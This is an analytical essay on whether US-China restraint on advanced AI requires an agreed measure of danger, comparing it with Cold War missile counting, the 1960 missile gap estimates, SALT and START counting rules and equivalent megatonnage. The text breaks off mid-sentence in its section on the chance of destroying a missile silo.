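# Countable warheads, contested AI metrics and agreement between rivals on danger

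## The argument that rivals need a common measure of danger

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear forces through treaties that, from 1972, capped the number of missile launchers each side could have. Each government checked the other's total by satellite. In the 2020s, officials and scholars began to ask whether the United States and China could restrain advanced artificial intelligence in a comparable way, but many found it unclear what the two governments would count.

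An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based missile that can reach another continent, and a submarine-launched ballistic missile can do so from the sea. Both carry warheads, which are the explosive devices. A launcher is the silo, mobile vehicle or submarine tube that fires the missile. Yield is the energy a warhead releases, stated as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount (about 15,000 tons for the Hiroshima bomb). In AI, a frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers and outside testers score models. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOPs (one FLOP is one operation). Superintelligence is AI that surpasses humans in nearly every field.

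### The five premises

The worry about counting can be set out as an argument:

1. The superpowers could count each other's weapons, and they reached nearly the same figure.
2. From that figure they could tell how great the danger was.
3. They had to agree on the danger before their fear could become restraint.
4. No measure of AI does the same work.
5. So shared fear of AI will not produce restraint until such a measure exists.

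Premise 5 is really the conclusion, and the other four premises don't quite establish it. Premise 3 concerns one pair of rivals in one period. To support a conclusion about AI, it has to hold for rivals in general, or at least for the United States and China now.

Premise 2 matters more than it seems to. If it is false, the superpowers limited their launchers without learning from the count how much danger they were in. An agreed number was then enough for a treaty, whether or not it measured danger. An AI treaty would likewise need only a number that both governments accept, which is a much easier requirement to meet than a common measure of danger.

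The word "restraint" is also ambiguous. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that states have often held back under non-binding agreements, and sometimes through tacit cooperation with no agreement. A treaty limit needs a figure that both sides can write down, but tacit restraint may not, so premise 3 could be true of treaties without being true of restraint in general.

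### Legibility and the Soviet test of 1949

Legibility is the degree to which outsiders, including rivals, can observe a danger and interpret it the same way. People can observe a danger without agreeing on how to interpret it, as happened for some weeks in 1949, when American aircraft picked up traces of the first Soviet atomic bomb.

The US Air Force had prepared to detect a Soviet test. It fitted filter-paper scoops to three squadrons of B-29 weather aircraft, whose routes included Japan, Alaska and the North Pole. In October 1948 a joint board of the armed forces approved routine flights across the likely path of Soviet debris, according to Physics Today (1996). The Soviet Union exploded its bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949, and the radioactive traces the Americans then found set off their detection system's 112th alert. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111,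 according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. On 9 September the director of the CIA could report to President Truman only "an abnormal radio-active contamination" in the North Pacific, in a memorandum that Foreign Policy later featured. After more sampling flights, analysis by Los Alamos and a private laboratory, and secret consultations with the British, Truman announced the finding on 23 September in the statement *Atomic Explosion Occurs in the U.S.S.R.* (1949).

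The American government took 25 days after the explosion to reach a finding it was willing to defend. Even then, some senior officials did not believe it until they saw corroborating intelligence, as Iskander Rehman notes in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. But there was debris to analyse, and the doubters eventually accepted the finding.

Rehman claims that a rival's crossing into superintelligence would leave nothing comparable to those filter papers. Neither side's intelligence gathering would be good enough to tell when the threshold had been passed, and people might take a long time to accept that it had, especially if the system did not match their idea of intelligence. Rehman cites the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 and the cheap, capable models of the Chinese company DeepSeek as precedents for misjudging a rival's progress.

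This is a forecast about a system nobody has built, and the comparison makes nuclear monitoring look somewhat better than it was. The filters detected one event. They did not count Soviet bombs or give warning of the test, which came one to four years sooner than American analysts had expected, according to History News Network. AI may also have no single event to detect. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that a state either has nuclear weapons or does not, while the strategic value of AI rises gradually with performance. The essay allows that superintelligence might be an exception. If it isn't, better sensors would not help much, because there would be no threshold for them to detect.

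### Stock, effect and likelihood

Two governments that both call something dangerous may still disagree about the stock (what exists), the effect (what it would do) or the likelihood (how probable the disaster is). They might agree that one of them has 1,000 missile silos but disagree about how many people the missiles would kill, or agree on the deaths but disagree about the chance of war in the next ten years. Counting launchers resolves only disagreements about the stock. Premise 2 requires the count to provide information about the effect and the likelihood too, and whether it did is a historical question.

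In AI, even the stock is hard to measure. Inspectors could count chips, data centres or models, but a developer can run many copies of one model at once, and two models of the same size can differ widely in what they can do.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Scholars repeatedly note in these works that diffuse, fast-changing software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, and that there is no international consensus on AI risk like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. In this scheme, the first difference concerns the stock and the second concerns evidence of effect, which Hiroshima supplied without anyone counting anything. Inspecting data centres would not supply that evidence for AI. RAND's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* also compares technologies on consensus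 about risk and on controllable physical assets as separate characteristics, which seems right because a technology could easily have one without the other.

### Agreement and validity

A number that everyone accepts may still be a poor measure of the danger. How well it tracks the danger is called its validity. A missile with one warhead adds as much to a launcher count as a missile with ten, so two governments could agree on the exact count and both be misled. Conversely, an intelligence agency may have an accurate estimate that the rival rejects or has never seen.

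The argument needs a measure that is valid and that rivals agree on, though people who state it often ask for only one of these. Premise 1 is about agreement and premise 2 is about validity. Premise 4 could be true because rivals don't agree on any AI measure, or because the measures they might agree on aren't valid. Rivals can solve the first problem by negotiating, but the second requires research.

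Parts of the nuclear danger were also hard to measure. Seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear explosion from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over on-site inspections to police a complete test ban. In early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three a year and the United States was asking for seven. Daley (2026) stresses in *Proving the Negative* that neither figure came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgment about how much doubt a government should accept. The two sides still signed a treaty later that year, which left out underground tests and restricted those that were easier to detect.

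### Knowing what the other side thinks

Even if both governments privately agree on a valid number, they may still enter an AI race. Suppose each values joint restraint at 3, racing while the other holds back at 2, both racing at 1, and holding back alone at 0. If a government believes the other will hold back with probability *q*, holding back has an expected value of 3*q*, and racing has an expected value of 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is better only if *q* is above one half.

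In this example both governments are frightened enough to prefer joint restraint to anything else. If each thinks the other is complacent, both will race anyway, and each will take the other's racing as proof of complacency. What would help is for each to know that the other reads the danger as it does, and to know that this is mutual. (With other payoffs, where racing alone beats joint restraint, no amount of mutual knowledge is enough by itself.)

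In September 1949, American officials knew about the Soviet bomb, but Soviet leaders, according to History News Network, had no idea that the United States could detect one. After Truman's announcement, which evidently shocked them, each side knew what the other knew.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter one another from bids for AI dominance by being ready to sabotage such bids. It holds that this readiness, too, must be common knowledge, or a rival could misread an attack and escalate. A critical essay, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), argues that where observation is poor, a government that suspects its rival sees it as close to superintelligence may expect an attack and decide to strike first. The rival can reason the same way, which adds to the pressure on both to strike first.

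Premise 3 requires shared threat assessment, which means that rivals roughly agree on how large a danger is and where it comes from, and both know that they agree. The source matters because fears of different dangers can lead governments to act differently. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) separates three dangers of a race: that the rival wins it, that it sets off a war, and that humans lose control of the AI. Two governments that each fear the other's victory are both afraid of AI, but their fear gives them a reason to go faster. Fear of losing control gives them a reason to slow down, because that danger comes from the technology, whoever builds it. "Shared fear" in premise 5 therefore has to mean fear of a common danger, or the conclusion is true for reasons unrelated to measurement.

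Governments can also work towards a shared assessment without using numbers. Before Presidents Trump and Xi's summit in May 2026, a commentary from the British institute Chatham House, *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026), urged them to tell each other how they saw the risk that AI would cause nuclear escalation.

### Who draws the contrast, and what they conclude

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told PBS that it is much easier to count missiles and warheads than to determine AI capability. The political scientist Sarah Kreps calls nuclear systems "hardware-bound, visible, and countable" and says that AI has no visible indicator like a missile count, in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy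 counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Rehman writes that Cold War arms control rested on a detailed understanding of what each arsenal contained.

These writers state premises 1 and 4, but most of them don't go on to premise 5. Sullivan expects talks with China as serious and technical as those of the Cold War. Rendall and colleagues see the difficulty of counting as one way a race could lead to war, since two governments might misjudge the balance of power and each expect to win. They put more emphasis on the loss of human control over AI, and they want the United States to prioritize AI safety, on its own and in cooperation with others, and to avoid provoking a race. Kreps thinks that tracking compute, auditing hardware and monitoring energy use could let states signal what they are doing without intrusive inspection.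 Kreps also describes 1945 to 1962 as a time of deep uncertainty and repeated crises between the superpowers, so premise 1 can be true only of the later Cold War.

The view closest to premise 5 in this literature is probably one that Hatz attributes to Boudreaux and colleagues. They argue that the superpowers could agree on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only once each was vulnerable to the other, and that a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability in AI would be. This supports premise 3. But a shared understanding need not be a measure, and Hatz does not report them as claiming that it must be.

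Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same RAND collection as Kreps, are also pessimistic about AI treaties, but for a different reason. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are nearly indistinguishable and spread throughout the economy. An inspector who saw enough to check compliance would also see commercial and military secrets. On this account, governments would refuse to let a rival take the measurements even if a good measure existed.

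*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) states premise 4 most strongly. It calls AI development "fundamentally unverifiable" because developers can copy a model instantly and train one covertly, and because testing for a dangerous capability means building the system that the test was supposed to prevent. The point about copying is hard to dispute, but the one about covert training looks overstated for frontier models, given the resources needed to train one.

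### The part of AI that can be counted

Advanced AI, like a nuclear bomb, needs finite physical inputs. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, compare specialised chips with enriched uranium and plutonium, and say that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power. They think the similarity largely ends there, because very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly. Daley describes a large training run as a fairly visible industrial event because it needs thousands of chips and the power, cooling and networking to run them. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is even more hopeful. According to Hatz's summary, Baker argues that verifying an AI treaty might become no harder than verifying nuclear treaties has been, provided that governments focus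 on chips and develop the methods in advance.

If that is right, premise 4 is too strong, at least about agreement. Rivals might well accept a common count of chips or training compute, but it is still doubtful that such a count would be a valid measure of danger. Daley calls training compute "a feasible warning indicator, not capability itself", because better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations and a model can gain abilities from extra computation after training.

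Daley also argues that, however good the measure, a government that expects a lasting monopoly from its lead in AI has no reason to join a scheme that gives its rival warning, because it would lose from that warning. Monitoring can reassure two governments only if they already want restraint.

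## How the superpowers came to agree on missile counts

Premise 1 is that the superpowers could count each other's weapons and reached nearly the same figure. That is about right for missile launchers in the 1970s but badly wrong for the late 1950s, when the American intelligence agencies could not agree on how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. They were working from much the same secret evidence, and nearly all of them guessed too high.

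### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an ICBM, and in October it launched Sputnik. That December, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready for use between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). The United States expected to have 24 Atlas ICBMs in 1960 and 65 in 1961. People called the difference the missile gap.

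In a chapter included in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection edited by Bird and Bird, the journalist Fred Kaplan traces the figure of 500 to an earlier Air Force prediction of about 500 Soviet intercontinental bombers. CIA economists undercut that prediction when they worked out from tail numbers in photographs of the aircraft that the factory was building them in batches of five, not ten. After Sputnik, Kaplan writes, Air Force intelligence in effect swapped bombers for ICBMs and kept the number.

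The agencies recorded their disagreement in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), joint judgments in which any agency could enter a dissent. In the August 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, later published by the State Department, they conceded that they had no direct evidence of how fast the Soviet Union was producing ICBMs. They also could not positively identify any operational launch site outside the test range. They therefore outlined three possible Soviet programmes. Programme A would yield 400 launchers by mid-1963, programme B 700 and programme C 200. The Director of Central Intelligence thought A was closest to the truth, the Air Force chose B, and the Army and Navy chose C. The State Department and two Pentagon offices expected something between A and B.

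The Air Force's estimate of Soviet missiles depended heavily on its view of Soviet aims. Its intelligence chief believed that Soviet leaders wanted enough military superiority to force their will on the United States or to destroy it as a world power, which would require a great many missiles. The Army's intelligence chief thought the lack of sightings was evidence, and that ignoring it led to overestimates. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, estimated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen any sign of them. A working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch locations that year and could confirm only the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. The Air Force answered that American intelligence was missing the evidence, which was hard to refute because U-2 spy planes had not yet photographed large parts of the Soviet Union.

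In 1960, officials often started from a belief about how dangerous the Soviet Union was and arrived at a missile count that fitted it. This is the reverse of Premise 2, under which governments learned how great the danger was from the count. Money probably influenced the counts too. Bird and Bird point out that the most exaggerated figures came from the Air Force, the service most likely to gain from a large Soviet threat. The Army and Navy, which gave the lowest figures, were competing with it for the same budget.

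Sherman Kent ran the office that drafted the estimates. In a draft briefing of February 1961, which Stoertz later found, he wrote that the evidence on production and deployment was so fragmentary that the agencies would have preferred to give no figures. They gave them because the ICBM was the one threat the United States had no answer to, and defence planners could not wait.

### What ended the dispute

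In August 1960 a satellite of the secret CORONA programme returned film of the Soviet Union for the first time. That mission yielded more usable photography than all 24 U-2 flights combined, though at a lower resolution. A second successful mission in December photographed an ICBM site, and photographs from June and July 1961 showed two more launch complexes.

Analysts recognised the sites because they closely resembled installations already photographed at the test range. This resemblance also let analysts rule out suspected locations, which mattered more. Bird and Bird explain that the hard task was to show that a large force did not exist, and for that the satellites had to cover nearly all the places where it could have been.

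Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, reported in the spring of 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was bluffing. American monitoring of the Soviet test range showed that two new types of ICBM were being flight-tested, which suggested an explanation for the missing launchers. The first Soviet ICBM flew well but was enormous, needed elaborate support facilities and could not hold its fuel for long, so Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a handful and wait for a better missile.

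US intelligence agencies took some months to revise their official figures. In *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor* (September 1961), the acting director of the CIA told the White House that estimates of Soviet launchers in mid-1961 ran from "a few" to 125, and that the agencies' central estimate of 50 to 100 was "probably too high". On 21 September the agencies cut the figure to between 10 and 25 in a new estimate, NIE 11-8/1-61, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

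For the low estimate, the agencies assumed that the Soviet Union could fire only from the test range and perhaps one other complex. The high estimate allowed for a few complexes that the satellites might have missed, because the agencies had good coverage of only a little over half of the most likely deployment areas. The Air Force dissented again, putting the number at about 50 and expecting 250 by mid-1963.

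Later analysis of the whole Soviet programme produced the actual numbers, which Bird and Bird reprint. The table sets them beside the successive estimates.

| Estimate | Launchers in 1961: main estimate | Launchers in 1961: Air Force | Mid-1963: main estimate | Mid-1963: Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
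| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 75–125 | about 250 |
| Actual number | 4 (mid-1961) | | 91 | |

Even the September estimate was too high for 1961, but its forecast for mid-1963 was right. The Army and Navy also deserve some credit, because in June they had put the current number at "a few".

The revision applied only to missiles that could reach the United States. In the same estimate, the agencies confirmed that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO targets in Europe.

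By late 1961 the American government had learned roughly how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had, which Soviet leaders already knew. A good count may have been necessary for the later treaties, but it clearly wasn't enough to produce one, since the two governments didn't agree to limit launchers for more than ten years. The earlier false count had helped to start or speed up about a dozen American strategic weapons programmes, and the competition continued after the count was corrected. According to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, a history on the Atomic Archive website, Soviet ICBMs rose from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the years of the first arms talks alone.

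### From an American count to a common one

Missiles were countable partly for physical reasons. A silo is large, stays in one place and takes a long time to build. According to the September 1961 estimate, a Soviet programme of 100 or more new launchers a year would require so much construction beforehand that US intelligence would detect it.

The American agencies had settled on the launcher as their main unit in February 1960, for practical reasons. In their August estimate, they noted that a launcher comes with fuel stores, guidance equipment, maintenance facilities and housing. A spare missile in a warehouse has none of these and is much harder to find. Counting launchers also shows roughly how many missiles a country can fire at once.

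The next step was to make satellite photography acceptable. In 1962 the United States did not admit that it had reconnaissance satellites. Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official who later joined the arms talks, was executive secretary of a secret committee on the subject. In an oral history, the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training's *Ambassador Raymond L. Garthoff* (1998), he recalls that the committee discussed how much officials could say about the programme in public, to which the general answer was "None", and how to persuade the Soviet Union and other countries that photographing a state from orbit was legitimate.

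Diplomats came to call these satellites and other remote sensors "national technical means of verification," a discreet term for whatever a state uses to check a rival's weapons without entering its territory. The Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 in 1960 for taking reconnaissance photographs, but it agreed to protect national technical means in the May 1972 agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), and again in SALT II in 1979. Article XV of the 1979 treaty, which the American Presidency Project reproduces as the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, committed each side not to interfere with the other's national technical means and not to use deliberate concealment to defeat them.

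The parties also adopted rules that helped keep the number of launchers close to the number of missiles. According to the 1961 estimate, a Soviet launcher could probably fire a second missile some hours after the first, so the launcher count might understate the number of missiles. In SALT II each side agreed not to develop systems for rapidly reloading ICBM launchers and not to store extra missiles at launch sites. Each also agreed not to move its fixed launchers or start building new ones.

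### Whose numbers the negotiators used

Most of the Soviet figures in the SALT I talks seem to have come from the Americans. William Van Cleave, an adviser to the American delegation, told a Senate subcommittee in July 1972 that the Soviet side had refused to go into "detail or specifics" (U.S. Senate, *International Negotiation*, 1973). Van Cleave was a sharp critic of the agreements and wanted to show that the Americans had been naive, but he was citing President Nixon's report on this point.

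Soviet secrecy is part of the explanation. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, told a later conference that the military had withheld information from Soviet diplomats. "We did not even know the names of our own weapons," he says in the transcript held by the National Security Archive, so the diplomats used the American names. He saw the bomber that the West called the Backfire only in a photograph in an American magazine. His account is good evidence about the diplomats' vocabulary, but it does not show that the Soviet government lacked figures, because the generals had them.

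The best direct evidence is the State Department's published record of a meeting in Moscow on 25 May 1972, the day before the signing. In this *Memorandum of Conversations*, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, bargains over submarines with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and a deputy chairman of the Council of Ministers, Leonid Smirnov. The two sides had already agreed to limit the Soviet Union to 62 modern submarines with 950 launch tubes. To reach that limit, the Soviet Union would have to retire old missiles as it added new submarines. The negotiators still had to settle how many tubes it could have before it had to start retiring them.

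Smirnov said that the Soviet Union had 48 modern submarines with 16 missile tubes each, for a total of 768 tubes. Kissinger replied that the Americans believed it had 41 to 43, or 656 to 688 tubes. Kissinger also wanted to include about 100 missiles on older submarines, which the Americans called the G class (diesel) and the H class (nuclear). Smirnov asked what the letters stood for. Late that night, the negotiators settled on a starting figure of 740 that included the H class. Kissinger told the Soviet side that it didn't have to confirm the figure. About 70 missiles on the G class remained in dispute.

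The figure of 740 missiles was a negotiated limit, which the two sides could agree on without first agreeing how many submarines the Soviet Union had. If the H class carried about 30 missiles, as Kissinger's figures imply, the settlement left 710 for modern boats. That was enough for about 44 submarines, slightly more than the Americans thought existed and well below the Soviet claim. Kissinger had even suggested saying nothing about the current number of Soviet submarines and attaching the obligation to the next one built.

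This record covers only submarines. The 1972 agreement froze construction of new fixed launchers for land-based missiles without stating how many each side had, so the Soviet Union did not have to confirm any figure. The Soviet Union could easily look up the American numbers because Americans argued about their forces in public, which Dobrynin remembered with some amusement.

The two sides settled the dispute over G-class submarines by defining which missiles counted. Kissinger proposed counting the missiles on those submarines only if the Soviet Union replaced them with modern ones. SALT II adopted the same rule. It counted every ballistic missile launcher on nuclear-powered submarines, but only launchers of modern missiles on other submarines.

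### The signed figures of 1979

In November 1974, President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok to limit each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers. They also set a limit of 1,320 on systems with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which allow one missile to send several warheads to separate targets. These limits became the framework of SALT II, according to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website.

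This time the two governments signed a memorandum giving agreed numbers for what each possessed on 1 November 1978. The Federation of American Scientists (1979) also reproduces the memorandum, and the two totals in the table are sums of its entries.

| Category | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| – for MIRVed missiles | 550 | 576 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 950 |
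| – for MIRVed missiles | 496 | 128 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 |
| **All launchers and bombers** | **2,284** | **2,504** |
| **MIRVed missile launchers** | **1,046** | **704** |

The Soviet Union led by 220 on the total, and the United States led by 342 on MIRVed missiles. Each government could therefore tell its public that it was behind, and both could call the treaty equal. The 950 Soviet submarine launchers matched the limit Kissinger and Brezhnev had agreed on in 1972.

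Under the first ceiling of 2,400, the Soviet Union would have had to dismantle 104 launchers or bombers, while the United States could have added 116. A second ceiling of 2,250, due to take effect in 1981, would have required the Soviet Union to cut 254 and the United States 34. The limit of 1,200 on MIRVed missile launchers was much looser and left room for another 154 American and 496 Soviet launchers.

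Each side also declared its holdings on the day of signature, 18 June 1979. The Soviet total was still 2,504, but the number of launchers for MIRVed missiles, which carry several warheads each, had risen from 704 to 752 in less than eight months.

The two sides had the same count partly because they had agreed to leave out some weapons that worried one side or the other. The treaty listed the types of aircraft that counted as heavy bombers, and the Soviet Backfire was not among them. Brezhnev instead gave President Carter a separate written statement about it and confirmed that production would not exceed 30 a year. Soviet negotiators had earlier tried to include American nuclear forces based near Soviet territory, but failed.

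The Americans probably didn't simply accept whatever the Soviet Union declared. Stoertz wrote in 1968 that American intelligence had been able to keep an accurate, up-to-date record of Soviet ICBM launchers since the early 1960s, so a false declaration would have been easy to spot. The Senate never approved SALT II, so the treaty never entered into force, but the signed data are still the clearest support for premise 1.

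### Warheads that satellites could not see

A satellite could photograph a silo but not count the warheads on the missile inside, so it could not distinguish a MIRVed missile from a single-warhead missile in an identical silo. But each side could observe the other's flight tests, using radar and the radio signals that missiles sent back to their engineers. Someone who had discussed the matter with Soviet officials told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that a test ban was "the real handle" for verifying any ban on MIRVs.

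SALT II used a counting rule, a treaty convention that assigns a number to a weapon by its type, whatever it carries. Once a country had developed and tested a type of launcher for MIRVed missiles, every launcher of that type counted as MIRVed, even if some held missiles with one warhead. Each side also promised not to test an existing type of ICBM with more warheads than that type had already carried in tests. The two governments accepted the risk of counting too many so that neither had to take the other's word for what a particular silo held.

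The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed in July 1991, extended the method to warheads. It limited each side to 1,600 launchers and bombers and 6,000 "accountable" warheads. Officials calculated the accountable total by multiplying the number of deployed missiles of each type by the number of warheads the treaty assigned to that type. The large Soviet SS-18 counted as ten warheads and the American Minuteman III as three, so 100 SS-18s added 1,000 to the Soviet total regardless of how many warheads they carried. Inspectors could examine selected missiles to check that none carried more than its assigned number.

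Everyone knew that the same approach undercounted the weapons on bombers. A heavy bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, although it could carry many bombs. This was partly a policy choice, since bombers take hours to reach their targets and are less useful for a surprise attack. The superpowers agreed exactly on the accountable total, though both knew it was not the number of weapons that would arrive in a war.

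Mobile missiles were harder to count because they drive around so that an enemy cannot find and destroy them. A protocol to SALT II would have banned their deployment for a few years. In the START negotiations, the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze acknowledged the conflict between hiding missiles and counting them, and said that the United States might drop its demand for a ban if the two sides could solve the verification problem, according to a *Memorandum of Conversation* published by the State Department. The American solution began with an exchange of data. START I eventually permitted mobile missiles but confined them to declared areas, except during certain exercises and movements.

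The New START treaty of 2010 limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. It replaced the assigned numbers for missiles with a count of the warheads actually on each deployed missile, although a bomber still counted as one warhead. The United States and Russia exchanged data twice a year, notified each other when they moved or changed weapons, and gave each missile a unique identifying number. Each country could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, including up to ten at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile, and the hosts opened it so the inspectors could count the warheads, which stayed under covers.

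The inspections covered very few missiles, but they made lying risky. Suppose a country has put extra warheads on one missile in ten, and inspectors pick missiles at random. The chance that a year's ten inspections all miss the cheating is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. After two years and twenty inspections, it falls to about 12 per cent. No satellite could have provided that assurance, and the inspections required a level of access that the Soviet Union of 1961 would not have considered. They ended when the parties stopped cooperating, well before the treaty lapsed in 2026.

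So the treaties that relied on the countable arsenal of premise 1 also helped make it countable. Nearly twelve years passed between the first CORONA film and the first agreed limits on launchers, and almost nineteen before the two governments signed a common table of data. Comparing AI measures with that table means comparing the start of one process with a late stage of another. A better comparison is with 1960, when American agencies shared most of their evidence but their forecasts for the Soviet programme still differed by a factor of more than three. Even this analogy is limited, because the agencies in 1960 knew what object they were looking for, and once they had photographs of the test range they knew what a launch site looked like.

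## What launcher counts left out: yield, accuracy and intent

In 1979 the Soviet Union had 1,398 ICBM silos, according to the Soviet documents used in Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). The data the two governments signed for SALT II give the same number of ICBM launchers, so premise 1 is accurate for ICBMs. Yet in the same years many American officials came to believe that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy almost all of the American ones in their silos. The Soviet military's own test results indicated that they couldn't. Premise 2 holds that the superpowers could tell from the count how great the danger was, but these officials overestimated the danger despite having an accurate count.

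### The same arsenals by different measures

A launcher count weights every missile equally. American analysts knew this was misleading and used several other measures, but which side was ahead depended on the measure. The Congressional Budget Office, in *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978), used public estimates to project both arsenals to the mid-1980s. In the table, megatons are the warheads' total yield, and equivalent megatons adjust that total to reflect the area the warheads could destroy.

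| Measure | United States | Soviet Union | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers and bombers | 2,180 | 2,438 | Soviet Union, 1.1 to 1 |
| Warheads | 13,904 | 8,294 | United States, 1.7 to 1 |
| Megatons | 3,333 | 10,111 | Soviet Union, 3.0 to 1 |
| Equivalent megatons | 4,581 | 8,622 | Soviet Union, 1.9 to 1 |

Another common measure was throw-weight, the most weight a missile can deliver, counting its warheads, its decoys and the small final stage that releases them. According to the CIA's *US-USSR Offensive Strategic Force Balance* (1976), the Soviet Union had held a wide lead in missile throw-weight since the late 1960s because it built larger missiles. But the two sides had been roughly level since the early 1970s if bomber payloads were included. The report's key findings list four measures on which the Soviet Union led and three on which the United States did. The CIA concluded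 that it had become "increasingly difficult" to say which country had the advantage.

Even the warhead totals were uncertain. Norris and Cochran, in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946-1989*, put the totals at the end of 1978 at 11,031 American and 5,516 Soviet warheads. The Defense Department's public figures for the next day, 1 January 1979, were 9,200 and 5,000. Norris and Cochran attribute such gaps to secrecy, different counting standards and politics between agencies. Their launcher total for the United States is also about 200 lower than the one in the SALT II data, mainly because the treaty included old B-52 bombers in storage in Arizona. (The United States had about twice as many warheads on either set of figures, so the disagreement didn't affect the ranking.)

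With so many measures available, people could choose the one that suited their argument. When critics complained that SALT I left the Soviet Union with more missiles, Kissinger's office answered in its *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) that the United States was ahead in "the most important characteristics", such as warheads and equivalent megatons. According to the CIA's later report, the American lead in equivalent megatons ended at about that time.

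The choice of measure also divided the American government while it prepared for SALT II. At a breakfast in August 1974, Kissinger asked whether the United States could give the Soviet Union an edge in launchers in return for an edge in MIRVed missiles. James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, replied that MIRVs were "a lot of crap", because accuracy and throw-weight were what mattered. The Pentagon's official history, *SALT II*, describes Schlesinger as wanting rough equality in throw-weight. Kissinger and the National Security Council staff tended to choose measures that the Soviet Union might accept, such as numbers of launchers and warheads.

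### Equivalent megatonnage

Raw megatons exaggerate the power of large warheads. The energy of an explosion spreads through a volume, which grows with the cube of the distance, while the area on the ground grows only with the square. To produce the same blast pressure twice as far away takes eight times the yield, but this destroys only four times the area. The area therefore grows with the yield to the power 2/3, as *The Energy from a Nuclear Weapon*, an explainer on the Atomic Archive website, sets out. For *N* warheads that each have a yield of *Y* megatons:

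equivalent megatons = *N* × *Y*^(2/3)

Launcher counts left out large differences in yield among R-36M missiles, which the Americans called the SS-18. Podvig lists three loads. About 30 of the missiles carried a single 20-megaton warhead, a few carried ten warheads of 0.4 megatons each, and most carried eight, four of 1 megaton and four of 0.4.

| Load on one R-36M | Launchers | Warheads | Megatons | Equivalent megatons, power 2/3 | Equivalent megatons, square root above 1 megaton |
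|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 20 megatons | 1 | 1 | 20 | 7.4 | 4.5 |
| Four of 1 and four of 0.4 | 1 | 8 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Ten of 0.4 megatons | 1 | 10 | 4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The single large warhead has five times the megatonnage of the ten small ones combined and more equivalent megatons (7.4 compared with 5.4), but it counts as one warhead and they count as ten.

The last column follows the CIA's convention, which uses the square root instead of the power 2/3 for warheads above one megaton. The CIA reasoned that a very large explosion wastes much of its force on land where there is little to destroy. This reverses the ranking and puts the 20-megaton warhead last. Our World in Data's *Estimated explosive power of nuclear weapons deliverable in first strike* (2026) also weights warheads differently depending on whether they exceed one megaton.

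The convention matters less for whole arsenals. Applying the square root to the Congressional Budget Office's projection would cut the Soviet total by about 6 per cent and leave the Soviet Union well ahead. A more basic problem is that the unit depended partly on the target. The CIA had derived its version from the best way to attack American cities, and it warned that Soviet cities would give a different value. The unit was also almost useless for assessing attacks on missile silos, which worried American planners most by the mid-1970s.

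### The chance of destroying a silo

A warhead has to explode very close to an underground concrete silo to destroy the missile inside. Analysts describe a missile's accuracy by its circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the target within which half of its warheads fall. If the misses scatter randomly and evenly in all directions, the chance that a warhead destroys a silo is

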